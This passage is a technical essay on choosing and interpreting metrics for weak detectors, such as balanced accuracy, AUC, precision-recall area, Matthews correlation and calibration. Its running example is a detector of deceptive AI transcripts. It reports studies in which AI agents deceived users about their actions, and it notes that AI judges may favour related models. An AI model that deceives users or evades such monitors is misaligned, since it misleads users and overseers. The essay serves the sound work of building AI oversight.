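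The difference in averages reached significance because the study had 66 participants with about 180 trials each in both conditions. Averaging that many trials reduced the standard error of the difference to 2 milliseconds but did not make a single trial more informative. The original paper reported an effect size of d = 0.27, but like Bond and DePaulo's 0.40, it was based on the spread between people.

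The reanalysis doesn't settle whether the 4.4-millisecond effect is real, but it removes the evidence that unconscious judgments are better than conscious ones. On the same scale, unconscious judgments were 50.6% accurate and conscious ones 49.6%. Franz and von Luxburg found the same reasoning in well-known brain research, including a 1998 study of numbers hidden from awareness. Participants who classified the numbers directly were right 52.6% and 54% of the time in two tests. A rough estimate from the published reaction times gave 55% for the supposedly unconscious route.

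Medical markers can fail in the same way. Pepe and colleagues measured how much a second blood marker for pancreatic cancer adds to the first. The second marker was clearly associated with the disease even after accounting for the first (odds ratio 2.54, p = 0.002). Yet at a false positive rate of 5%, adding it raised the share of cancers detected only from 68% to 71%.

### When a classifier misses a difference that exists

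The opposite mistake is to conclude from an unimpressive accuracy that two groups don't differ. Accuracy ignores how far each score is from the threshold, so an accuracy test needs more items than a test that compares the average scores. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve and the threshold is already at the midpoint between the two averages, the accuracy test needs about 1.57 (π/2) times as many items. For a true accuracy of 55%, that means 783 items instead of about 500.

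The loss is usually greater because we also have to train the classifier. For a standard linear classifier trained on half the data and tested on the other half, Rosenblatt and colleagues derived that the accuracy test needs at least 6.3 times as many samples as a direct comparison of the group averages. This result holds for very large samples. They also used both tests to look for brain regions whose activity differed between human voices and other sounds, in scans from about 200 people who each heard 20 sounds of each kind. They found 441 regions by testing a classifier's accuracy and 1,232 by directly testing the difference in average activity, with 399 regions found by both. Both tests used the same shuffling procedure and the same limit on false discoveries.

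Rosenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why accuracy can miss a weak signal that direct tests detect. With 40 sounds per person, accuracy can take only a few dozen values, so small improvements in the data often leave it unchanged. Cross-validation also uses the data inefficiently, and settings that suit prediction can suppress a weak signal. Their simulations favour the direct tests to some extent, because the simulated groups differed in their averages, which is the kind of difference those tests are designed to detect. A comparison of averages could miss a signal that lies only in how measurements vary together.

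The choice of test should therefore depend on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether deception leaves any trace in a model's activations should compare the activations directly and report the size of the difference. If the goal is to flag individual transcripts, the researcher should measure how well a detector does so. Rosenblatt and colleagues agree that a direct test can't replace accuracy when someone needs a working predictor, as in medical diagnosis.

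### From chance to the best possible score

An accuracy of 40% is poor with two classes and fairly good with ten. A chance-corrected score puts both on one scale:

chance-corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

A small effect can be stated as a share of the possible improvement over chance, (score − chance)/(1 − chance), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. For detector A, this is (0.57 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 14%, the same value as Peirce's measure from the 1880s. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, uses the same formula, with chance set to the agreement expected from how often each rater uses each category.

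In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) use this scale to compare judges of research ideas. They turned 120 recent management articles into pitches of 120 to 150 words, without results or authors' names. The judges had to say which of four tiers of journal had published each article. Each tier had 30 pitches, so guessing gets 25%. The judges included 48 journal editors and board members, 11 leading language models from March 2026, and smaller models that the researchers fine-tuned on 4,479 other pitches labelled by tier. The researchers also gave some of the models pairs of pitches and asked which was better, a task on which guessing gets 50%.

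| Judge | Four tiers | Chance-corrected | Pairs | Chance-corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 11 models | 31.1% | 8% | | |
| GPT-5.2 High | 31.0% | 8% | 78.7% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 18% | 77.3% | 55% |
| Individual experts | 36.2% | 15% | | |
| Majority vote of experts | 41.6% | 22% | | |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 55.0% | 40% | 84.3% | 69% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 59.2% | 46% | | |

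Gong and colleagues conclude from the tier task that the leading models are close to chance. GPT-5.2 High captures only 8% of the available range on that task but 57% on the pair task, so it often picks the better of two pitches but puts the boundaries between tiers in the wrong places. Six of the 11 models never used the bottom tier, which limits them to 75%. The experts had a similar problem, with agreement barely above chance on exact tiers (a kappa of 0.047) but 0.31 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. Chance correction makes scores comparable across different numbers of classes, but it doesn't make the tasks equally hard.

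The experts' 41.6% comes from only the 89 pitches on which their votes didn't tie. The best fine-tuned model scored 17.6 points higher, with a standard error of about 7 points on the difference, so it is probably better at this task. It is less clear that the model judges ideas better, because it could learn what each tier's articles sound like from thousands of labelled examples. Gong and colleagues argue that surface cues can't explain the result because models without fine-tuning score near chance, but those models hadn't seen the labelled examples they would need to learn such cues. A better baseline would be a word-counting classifier trained on the same pitches. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 apparently learned something that survives a change of wording, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano mostly didn't. When the researchers shortened the pitches to two or three sentences, GPT-4.1 fell only from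 55.0% to 49.2%, but GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%.

### Wrong labels lower the ceiling

The formula above treats 100% as the best possible score, which is too high if some labels are wrong. Suppose a random share e of the labels in a balanced two-class test are wrong. A detector with true accuracy a then matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = 0.5 + (a − 0.5)(1 − 2e)

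With 10% wrong labels, a perfect detector scores 90% and one with a true accuracy of 60% scores 58%. If the chance-corrected score uses the real ceiling of 90% instead of 100%, the second detector gets (58 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 20%, the same as with perfect labels. Random label errors pull every score toward chance, but they remove only 2 points from a true accuracy of 60%, so they are seldom a good explanation for a score near 50%.

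Label errors distort balanced accuracy more when one class is rare. If only 2% of the honest transcripts in the invented set were mislabelled as deceptive, they would make up 38 of the 100 transcripts labelled deceptive. A perfect detector would then have a measured balanced accuracy of 81%, and detector A's measured 57% would correspond to a true value of about 61%.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how changing the labels can change measured accuracy. The study asked 12 language models whether the methods in machine-learning research proposals were sound. One set of labels came from conference reviewers, who had read the full papers with their results. For 327 of the proposals, researchers also supplied labels after reading only the hypothesis and the experimental plan, as the models did. For these proposals, the same model answers had an average balanced accuracy of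 59% against the reviewers' labels and 63% against the researchers' labels. The average was 64% on proposals where the two labels agreed, though these may also have been easier cases.

### Why expert agreement is an imperfect ceiling

When nobody knows the true answers, researchers often treat the rate at which experts agree with each other as the highest score a model could reach. This limit can be too low. If two experts are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of two-class items. A model that was always right would agree with either of them 80% of the time. In the study of research pitches, experts hardly agreed on tiers. A model could still reach 59% because the labels came from journals' decisions rather than from those experts.

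Expert agreement can also be too high a ceiling, because experts who share a mistaken belief agree with each other while being wrong. A model that judged correctly would then lose points. For both reasons, TASTE's estimate of 77% for human experts is a useful comparison for models but not a limit on them. Ho and colleagues have the same reservation about their researchers' judgments. Only one researcher labelled each proposal, so we can't tell from the data how often two would have agreed.

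Gong and colleagues suggest that differences in ceilings explain why their best fine-tuned models reached 85.5% in psychology and only 55.0% in public administration. That may be right, but they have no independent measure of either ceiling, and one could explain away any low score the same way. A ceiling must be at least as high as the best true accuracy anyone has achieved. The 11 models' average on the management pitches would be 18% of the way from chance to the ceiling if the ceiling were as low as 59.2%, and 8% of the way if it were 100%. Without a measured ceiling, the honest course is to report the raw score, the chance level and the range of plausible ceilings.

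## Choosing metrics when one class is rare

Detector A scores badly on nearly every metric, so it is a poor test of the metrics. Suppose a stronger detector, B, flags 70 of the invented set's 100 deceptive transcripts and 95 of its 1,900 honest ones.

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Matthews correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never flag | 95% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Detector A | 56.1% | 57% | 0.12 | 0.06 |
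| Detector B | 93.8% | 82.5% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Detector B is the most useful of the three. It finds most of the deception, and 42% of its flags are right, compared with 6.5% for detector A. Yet it makes 125 mistakes, while a detector that never flags anything would make only 100. Compared with never flagging, each correct flag removes one mistake and each false flag adds one, so a detector is more accurate only if more than half of its flags are right.

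That standard is hard to meet when positives are rare, and it treats a missed deception as no worse than a false alarm. Detector B catches 70 deceptive transcripts but raises 95 false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing a deceptive transcript is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Formulas and chance values

TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and p is the prevalence.

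| Metric | Formula | Chance value | Changes with prevalence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2 | 50% | No |
| Youden's J | TPR − FPR | 0 | No |
| AUC | probability that a random positive outscores a random negative | 0.5 | No |
| F1 | 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) | depends on the share flagged, at most 2p/(1 + p) | Yes |
| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 0 | Yes |
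| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − expected accuracy)/(1 − expected accuracy) | 0 | Yes |
| Precision-recall area | average of the precision at each positive's place in the ranking | p | Yes |

"No" in the last column covers only a change in the class mix while the detector's two rates stay the same, as *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) points out. If the new dataset also contains subtler lies, every metric in the table can change.

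To see the size of the effect, keep both detectors' rates fixed and suppose that half of the transcripts were deceptive instead of 5%. (The two areas assume that the scores follow bell curves of equal width.)

| Metric | A, 5% deceptive | A, 50% deceptive | B, 5% deceptive | B, 50% deceptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 57% | 57% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Youden's J | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
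| AUC | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| F1 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

Youden's J is the same as Peirce's measure from the tornado dispute. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so J and balanced accuracy always rank detectors in the same order.

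F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is close to the smaller of the two when they differ a lot. It can easily mislead near chance because its baseline depends on how common the positive class is. On the invented set, flagging every transcript scores 0.095, a little less than detector A's 0.12. If half the transcripts were deceptive, flagging every transcript would score 0.67, while detector A would score only 0.57.

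F1 also leaves out true negatives, so it depends on which class we call positive. If "honest" were the positive class, never flagging would score 0.974 and detector B would score 0.967. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, can also rank never flagging above a detector. Never flagging gets a macro-F1 of 0.49, and detector A gets 0.41.

One way to make F1 more stable is to have every detector flag the same number of items. *VAE-Inf* (2026) sets the share of items each detector flags equal to the share that are positive, p. In a set of credit card transactions, for example, each detector flags the top 0.17%. The number of false positives then equals the number of false negatives, so precision, recall and F1 are equal, and random guessing scores p on average.

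For kappa, the expected accuracy is that of random flagging at the same rate, which is 54.8% for detector A.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, and the area under it is often called average precision. For a random ranking of a very large set, this area equals the prevalence. For 2,000 items with 100 positives, the expected area is slightly higher, about 0.053. Detector A's 0.07 is about 0.02 above chance. Ranking a single deceptive transcript first contributes 0.01 by itself, so a margin this small needs a permutation test.

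### AUC or the precision-recall area

Many researchers think the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, makes detectors look better than they are when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made the best-known case for this view in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated a classifier that finds 500 of 1,000 positives at a false positive rate of 16%. With 1,000 negatives, it raises 160 false alarms, and about 75% of the cases it flags are positive. With 10,000 negatives, it raises 1,600 false alarms, and only about a quarter of the cases it flags are positive, although the ROC curve is the same.

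One study retested five tools that search for microRNA genes, using 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. RNAmicro had the best ROC AUC, 0.886, but its precision-recall area was only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower ROC AUC, 0.772, but about twice the precision-recall area, 0.106. Guessing would give a precision-recall area of 0.008, so even RNAmicro's was nearly seven times chance.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the idea that rare positives are a reason to prefer the precision-recall area. They prove that both areas are averages over the scores of the positives. For each positive's score t, take the false positive rate with the threshold at t, and the share of all items that score above t. Then

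AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (FPR(t)/share flagged at t)

The division in the second formula gives extra weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking, where few items are flagged. Suppose a detector ranks an honest transcript from the invented set just above a deceptive one. Swapping them raises the AUC by 1/190,000 wherever they are in the ranking, since there are 100 × 1,900 pairs. The swap raises the precision-recall area by 0.005 if they are in first and second place, but by about 0.0000008, some 6,000 times less, if they are in places 1,000 and 1,001 with 79 deceptive transcripts above them.

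Whether we want this extra weight depends on what the detector is for. McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision-recall area for picking a few candidates for expensive follow-up, such as molecules for a drug trial. They recommend the AUC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, and for screening where a missed case is very harmful.

Choosing improvements by precision-recall area can favor groups in which positives are more common. In simulations with 5% positives in one group and 1% in another, it mainly helped the 5% group, and in one version the detector got worse for the 1% group. Results on real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. A developer who chose a deception monitor this way might end up with one that works mostly in settings where lying is already common.

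Many papers claim, with little support, that the area under the precision-recall curve is the metric to use when positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues found this claim in 424 papers, of which 167 cited nothing for it and another 135 cited only works that don't make it. The usual citation is a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, which compares ROC and precision-recall curves but doesn't recommend the area under one over the other.

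*The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) objects that the precision-recall area depends on both the detector's skill and the share of positives in the test set. In simulations of three classifiers on 10,000 items with 50%, 10% and 1% positives, each classifier's AUC stayed the same while its precision-recall area changed drastically. Neither subtracting the chance value nor dividing by it removed the effect.

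Their experiments also show that the AUC does mislead when the extra negatives are easy to classify. Suppose we add 17,100 honest transcripts to the invented set, all of which score below every deceptive one. Detector A's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.96, although the detector is no better at telling the original transcripts apart. Its precision-recall area stays at 0.07. Adding 17,100 honest transcripts like the original ones would leave the AUC at 0.60, so the change in class ratio doesn't explain the rise.

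Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that readers who see only an AUC can badly underestimate the number of false alarms, and that two classifiers with the same AUC can differ at the top of the ranking. Richardson and colleagues accept the second point but prefer a partial AUC, which covers only false positive rates up to a limit and is rescaled to keep chance at 0.5. In their antibody example, a leading model beat a simple one by 0.02 on the full AUC and by 0.07 on the partial AUC. Their 10% limit is a convention from their field, and on the invented set it would allow 190 false alarms, too many for most monitoring.

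Papers still disagree about which metric to use when one class is rare. *VAE-Inf* cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the older advice to prefer the precision-recall curve to the ROC curve. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the area under either curve because neither area limits the share of flagged cases that are false positives. It instead measures the highest recall a detector can reach while keeping that share below a set level.

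Close to chance, one of the two areas can be above chance while the other is below it. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests methods for detecting when an AI agent's surroundings have changed from those it trained in. One of them, CUSUM, had an AUC of 0.495 and a precision-recall area of 0.556. The benchmark matches positives and negatives by time, which puts chance at about 0.5 for both areas. In the unmatched data, about 67% of items are positive, so a precision-recall area of 0.556 would be below chance. *OOD-RL-Bench* recommends the AUC as the main metric and the precision-recall area as a secondary check.

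### The Matthews correlation or balanced accuracy

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between the flags and the labels, each written as 0 or 1. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommended it over F1 and accuracy. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, also recommended it over balanced accuracy. Others have adopted it, including *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from a European medical imaging society.

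They mainly argue that the Matthews correlation is high only if four rates are all high: the accuracy on positives, the accuracy on negatives, the precision, and the share of unflagged items that are negative. A high balanced accuracy guarantees only three of these. In one of their examples, 101 people in 100,001 have a disease. A test finds 100 of them and clears 95% of the healthy people, so its balanced accuracy is 97%. But it also flags 5,000 healthy people, so only 2% of the people it flags have the disease, and the Matthews correlation is 0.14.

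A correlation of 0.14 looks close to guessing, and this test is nowhere near that. Chicco and colleagues say so themselves. They describe students who copy a quarter of the answers in a yes-or-no exam and guess the rest. Youden's J is then 0.25 on average, however many of the correct answers are "yes" and however often the students guess "yes". The Matthews correlation varies with both. With f for the share of items flagged, it equals

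J × √(p(1 − p)/(f(1 − f)))

Detector B flags 8.25% of the invented set, which makes the square root 0.79. Detector A flags 44.7%, nine times as many transcripts as are deceptive, so its square root is 0.44. The square root can also exceed 1. In another of their examples, with 90,000 positives and 11 negatives, the classifier flags everything except one negative. Its J is 0.09, but its Matthews correlation is 0.30.

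Zhu (2020) concludes in *On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset* that MCC deteriorates seriously when classes are imbalanced and is unsuitable for such data. *Mind your prevalence!* gives a worked example in which a model is restricted to the half of its items that suit it best. Its accuracy rises from 68% to 71% on positives and from 85% to 89% on negatives, but its MCC falls from 0.52 to 0.38 because the share of positives rises from 60% to 90%.

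Zhu's conclusion is too strong if the test set has the same prevalence as the real population. A low Matthews correlation then correctly shows that the flags and the labels match poorly in that population. But the prevalence in a test set is often just a result of how many negatives the researchers collected, and Chicco and colleagues advise ignoring the Matthews correlation in that case. They also advise against using it to compare classifiers tested on different datasets.

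*Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* calls balanced accuracy unsuitable under extreme imbalance because it gives the rare class too much weight. With very few positives, half of the score does depend on a handful of items. This makes the score noisy but not biased, and a correctly computed error bar will show the noise.

Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, points out that labels are often wrong, which causes problems for both J and the Matthews correlation. J doesn't depend on prevalence when the labels are correct, but it would if, for example, 2% of the honest transcripts were mislabelled. Foody also shows that a classifier with no more skill than a coin toss can get a fairly high Matthews correlation. This requires the classifier and the labels to share mistakes, since a real coin toss would be uncorrelated with any labels.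 Shared mistakes are a realistic worry when one language model supplies the labels and a similar one is the detector.

For a result barely above chance, balanced accuracy or J is the better main metric to report, because its distance from chance means the same thing in every test set. The choice of metric can change which classifier ranks first. Chicco and colleagues compared four methods of detecting colon cancer from gene activity. A decision tree ranked first on the Matthews correlation (0.447) and naive Bayes last (0.408), but naive Bayes ranked first on balanced accuracy (72.2%, against 71.5% for the tree). The data covered only 62 people, with about 12 in each test set, so either ranking could be due to chance.

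### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, for example to estimate how often a new model breaks a safety rule. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, ask which metric best identifies a good judge for this purpose. If a share x of the answers really break the rule, the judge will flag a share

y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x)

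When the true rate x differs between two models, the flagged rate y differs by J times as much. Suppose one model deceives in 5% of conversations and another in 10%. Detector A would flag 44.7% of the first model's conversations and 45.4% of the second's, while detector B would flag 8.25% and 11.5%. The true gap of 5 percentage points shrinks to 0.7 points with detector A and 3.25 points with detector B.

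In one example from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of 1,000 answers were violations. A sensitive judge found 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the other answers, while a stricter judge found 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The stricter judge scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but the sensitive judge, which Collot and colleagues consider the correct choice, scores higher on balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%.

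The sensitive judge preserves more of the gap between two models, but it also flags more answers, which makes the measured rates noisier. How well a judge detects a small gap depends on Youden's J divided by the standard deviation of a single flag, √(f(1 − f)), where f is the fraction of answers flagged. At a given prevalence, this ratio is proportional to the Matthews correlation. The two judges' correlations are 0.427 and 0.423, so the judges would be about equally good at detecting a small difference between models near that prevalence.

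Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each of which had to rank five models. Picking the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best ranking 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro-F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. They didn't include the Matthews correlation. They drew each judge's two rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing, unlike the judges developers choose between in practice.

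All of this assumes a judge has the same error rates on every model. If detector B's false positive rate were 5% on one model and 6% on another, the second would appear to deceive about 1.5 points more often than it does. Collot and colleagues warn that judges may favour answers from models related to them, and no choice of metric can correct for this bias.

### Matching the metric to the question

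| Question | Metric |
| --- | --- |
| How far is the detector from guessing? | Balanced accuracy or J |
| How well does it rank items, before anyone has set a threshold? | AUC |
| How good is the top of its ranking in this population? | Precision-recall area, with the prevalence beside it |
| How well do its flags match the labels in this population? | Matthews correlation |
| How much does it find with very few false alarms? | True positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1% |
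| Would we make fewer mistakes with it than without it? | Accuracy, compared with always naming the larger class |

A metric that suits the question can still be useless on a particular test set. Chang and colleagues therefore screened five metrics before using them to rank language models on the investor-relations task. They required a gap of at least 0.15 between a perfect score and the score from always giving the same answer, at least 50 items in the smallest group that determines the score, and differences between models at least as large as the standard error.

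Two of the metrics failed the screen. Always giving the same answer scored 0.91 on the metric that gives credit for near misses, which left little room for any model to do better. Accuracy on the worst class could depend on just the two strong refusals, in which case it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The screen was lenient on macro-F1 because Chang and colleagues counted all 253 replies as its support, although those same two refusals determine a fifth of the score. Setting such rules before seeing the rankings is still good practice, because it prevents researchers from dropping whichever metric produces an unwelcome result.

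### Training with few positives

Imbalance in the training data is a separate problem from imbalance in the test set, because choosing the examples that produce the best detector is different from deciding how to measure the detector we have.

A developer may have a huge number of honest transcripts and only a few confirmed cases of deception. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) examines whether the developer should train a probe on all of them or discard most of the honest transcripts to balance the classes.

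They trained several kinds of probe to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, with 1,750 ordinary emails as negatives. They trained the same kinds of probe to detect dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B on MASK, with 340 honest answers as negatives. For comparison, they also trained probes for both tasks on equal numbers of positives and negatives. They tested the email probes on text-message spam as well, which was absent from the training data. Every test set was half positive, so the imbalance in training couldn't affect how they measured the results.

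The table gives the average change from using all the negatives, for the five kinds of probe with the highest AUCs.

| Test set | Positives in training | Change in AUC | Change in true positive rate at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam emails | 1 to 10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1 to 10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Spam text messages | 1 to 10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
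| Spam emails | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50 to 150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages | 50 to 150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

The extra negatives helped on data like the training data when there were ten or fewer positives, but made little difference to the AUC when there were 50 or more.

On text messages with few positives, the extra negatives raised the AUC slightly but lowered the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. This can happen because the AUC covers the whole ranking, while the true positive rate at 1% depends on where the highest-scoring 1% of negatives lie. If a few ordinary messages get very high scores, the threshold has to rise above them and the probe misses real spam, even if the rest of the ranking has improved. The true positive rate at 1% is the metric that matters to someone who can tolerate very few false alarms. Tyagi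 and Heimersheim call the text message results inconclusive. The threshold at 1% is also hard to measure, since it would depend on only 19 honest transcripts even in the invented set.

Another language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote extra spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUC by 0.026 and the true positive rate by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the number tenfold or twentyfold made most probes worse. Some of the generated emails were very similar to each other, and the probes may have learned the generator's style. Spam is a much simpler concept than deception, so these gains may not carry over to detecting deception.

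### What resampling does to calibration

Two simple ways to balance a training set without new data are resampling, which copies positives or discards negatives, and reweighting, which makes each positive count for more in training. Tyagi and Heimersheim reweighted their linear probes even when they used all the negatives. With 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counted as much as 175 negatives.

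Both methods damage calibration. A detector is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 30% of the transcripts with a score of 0.3 are deceptive. Bayes' rule says that the odds of deception, given what the detector sees, are proportional to the odds before it looks. If training raises the share of positives from p to q, a detector that fits the altered data well will therefore report

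reported odds = true odds × (q/(1 − q))/(p/(1 − p))

Balancing the invented set changes the odds from 1 to 19 to 1 to 1, so the reported odds are 19 times too high.

| Reported probability | Corrected probability |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 99% | 84% |

Dividing a score's odds by 19 corrects it. The correction doesn't change the order of the transcripts, so the AUC and the precision-recall area stay the same. It is exact only if the copying, discarding or reweighting was random within each class and the detector fitted the altered data well. Synthetic examples can change what a typical positive looks like, and no single factor can undo that. Recalibrating the scores on separate data with the original class mix is the safest approach.

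Balancing the training data can also make a detector look better or worse when it has learned nothing new. Software usually flags an item when its reported probability exceeds 50%. If 5% of transcripts are deceptive, using that threshold after balancing is the same as flagging every transcript with more than a 5% chance of being deceptive. For calibrated scores, a threshold equal to the prevalence gives the highest balanced accuracy, and a threshold of 50% gives the highest accuracy. Balanced training can therefore raise balanced accuracy and lower accuracy just by moving the threshold. To check whether balancing improved the detector, a researcher can compare AUCs, or choose the best threshold for each version on separate data.

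### Split first, then resample

Resampling belongs only inside the training set. Suppose someone makes 19 copies of each deceptive transcript in the invented set, to match the 1,900 honest ones, and only then puts a random 20% of the items in a test set. Nearly every deceptive transcript in the test set will have a copy in the training set. A program that memorises the deceptive training texts and labels everything else honest would then be almost 100% accurate on the test set, even though it would label every new deceptive transcript honest.

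Synthetic examples can leak in the same way, since a reworded test transcript in the training set reveals much of the answer. Splitting the data first and then resampling only the training part prevents this. Cross-validation requires resampling separately within each training set. Tyagi and Heimersheim followed this order, generating their synthetic emails only from positives in the training set.

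Copying positives within a finished test set is less harmful but still misleading. The true positive rate doesn't change, but the test set still contains only 100 independent deceptive transcripts, so calculating the rate's standard error as if there were 1,900 would make it too small by a factor of √19, or about 4.4. Discarding honest transcripts until 100 remain avoids that mistake but wastes data, raising the standard error of detector A's balanced accuracy from 2.5 points to 3.5. Neither step is necessary, because balanced accuracy already gives the two classes equal weight.

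## From test set to real use: rare events, thresholds and whether a weak signal helps

The invented test set is 5% deceptive, but in real use a model might deceive its user in only one conversation in 1,000. Even if a detector's true and false positive rates stay the same, a much smaller share of its flags will be right.

### Precision when deception is rare

Let p be the prevalence. A random transcript is both deceptive and flagged with probability p × TPR, and both honest and flagged with probability (1 − p) × FPR. Precision is the deceptive part of that total:

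precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

This is Bayes' rule, and it is simpler in terms of odds:

odds of deception after a flag = odds before the flag × TPR/FPR

A flag from detector A multiplies the odds that a transcript is deceptive by 0.58/0.44, or about 1.3. A flag from detector B, which catches 70% of deceptive transcripts and flags 5% of honest ones, multiplies them by 14. If one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, the odds before the flag are 1 to 999, and a flag from detector B raises them only to 14 to 999.

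| Prevalence | Precision, A | Flags per million, A | Precision, B | Flags per million, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 6.5% | 447,000 | 42% | 82,500 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 441,400 | 12% | 56,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.13% | 440,140 | 1.4% | 50,650 |

The number of flags from detector A hardly falls as deception becomes rarer, because nearly all of them were already on honest transcripts. At 1 in 1,000, detector B raises 71 false alarms for every deceptive transcript it catches. At five minutes per transcript, one person working full-time would need more than two years to read its roughly 51,000 flagged transcripts. For half of its flags to be right, detector B's false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.07% with no loss of recall.

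Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. He imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even if a detector caught all 20 and flagged only one innocent record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system much more than the detection rate does.

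The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applies the same arithmetic to 10,000 hypothetical government employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes a polygraph with an AUC of 0.90, which is better than the research supports. With a threshold that catches eight spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail the test. A stricter threshold reduces that number to 39 but catches only two spies. If half of the 10,000 were guilty, as might be true of criminal suspects, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold.

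Published evaluations rarely test detectors at realistic prevalences. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that have been hijacked or behave abnormally in some other way. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test items, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One of their own detectors had an AUC of 0.879, but its precision was 7.6% at a prevalence of 2% and would be 0.4% at 1 in 1,000.

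The kind of negatives mattered about as much as their number. That detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision was 11.7% if all the negatives were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. The false positive rate in the formula therefore has to be measured on negatives like those in real use.

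A realistic prevalence can also change which detector looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble. The ensemble looks better in the main results, but its false positive rate is 9.4 times the single detector's. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's flags would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's.

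The real prevalence is usually unknown, and it can differ between models. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks, such as sorting email or returning a purchase, under pressures such as a conflicting order from an authority. A language model then checked each agent's report to the user against the record of its actions, and judged 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's to be deceptive. If detector B had the same error rates on both models, 82% of its flags would be correct for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20% for GPT-6 Astra.

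*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of prevalences. It also suggests checking only high-value moments, such as large bank transfers, where attacks may be more common.

### Recall at a fixed low false positive rate

When positives are rare, false alarms outnumber correct ones, so the natural remedy is a stricter threshold. The table shows how this would affect the two invented detectors if their scores followed bell curves of equal width.

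| False positive rate | Recall, A | Precision at 1 in 1,000, A | Recall, B | Precision at 1 in 1,000, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 9.8% | 0.20% | 70% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 0.24% | 44% | 4.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.31% | 18% | 15% |

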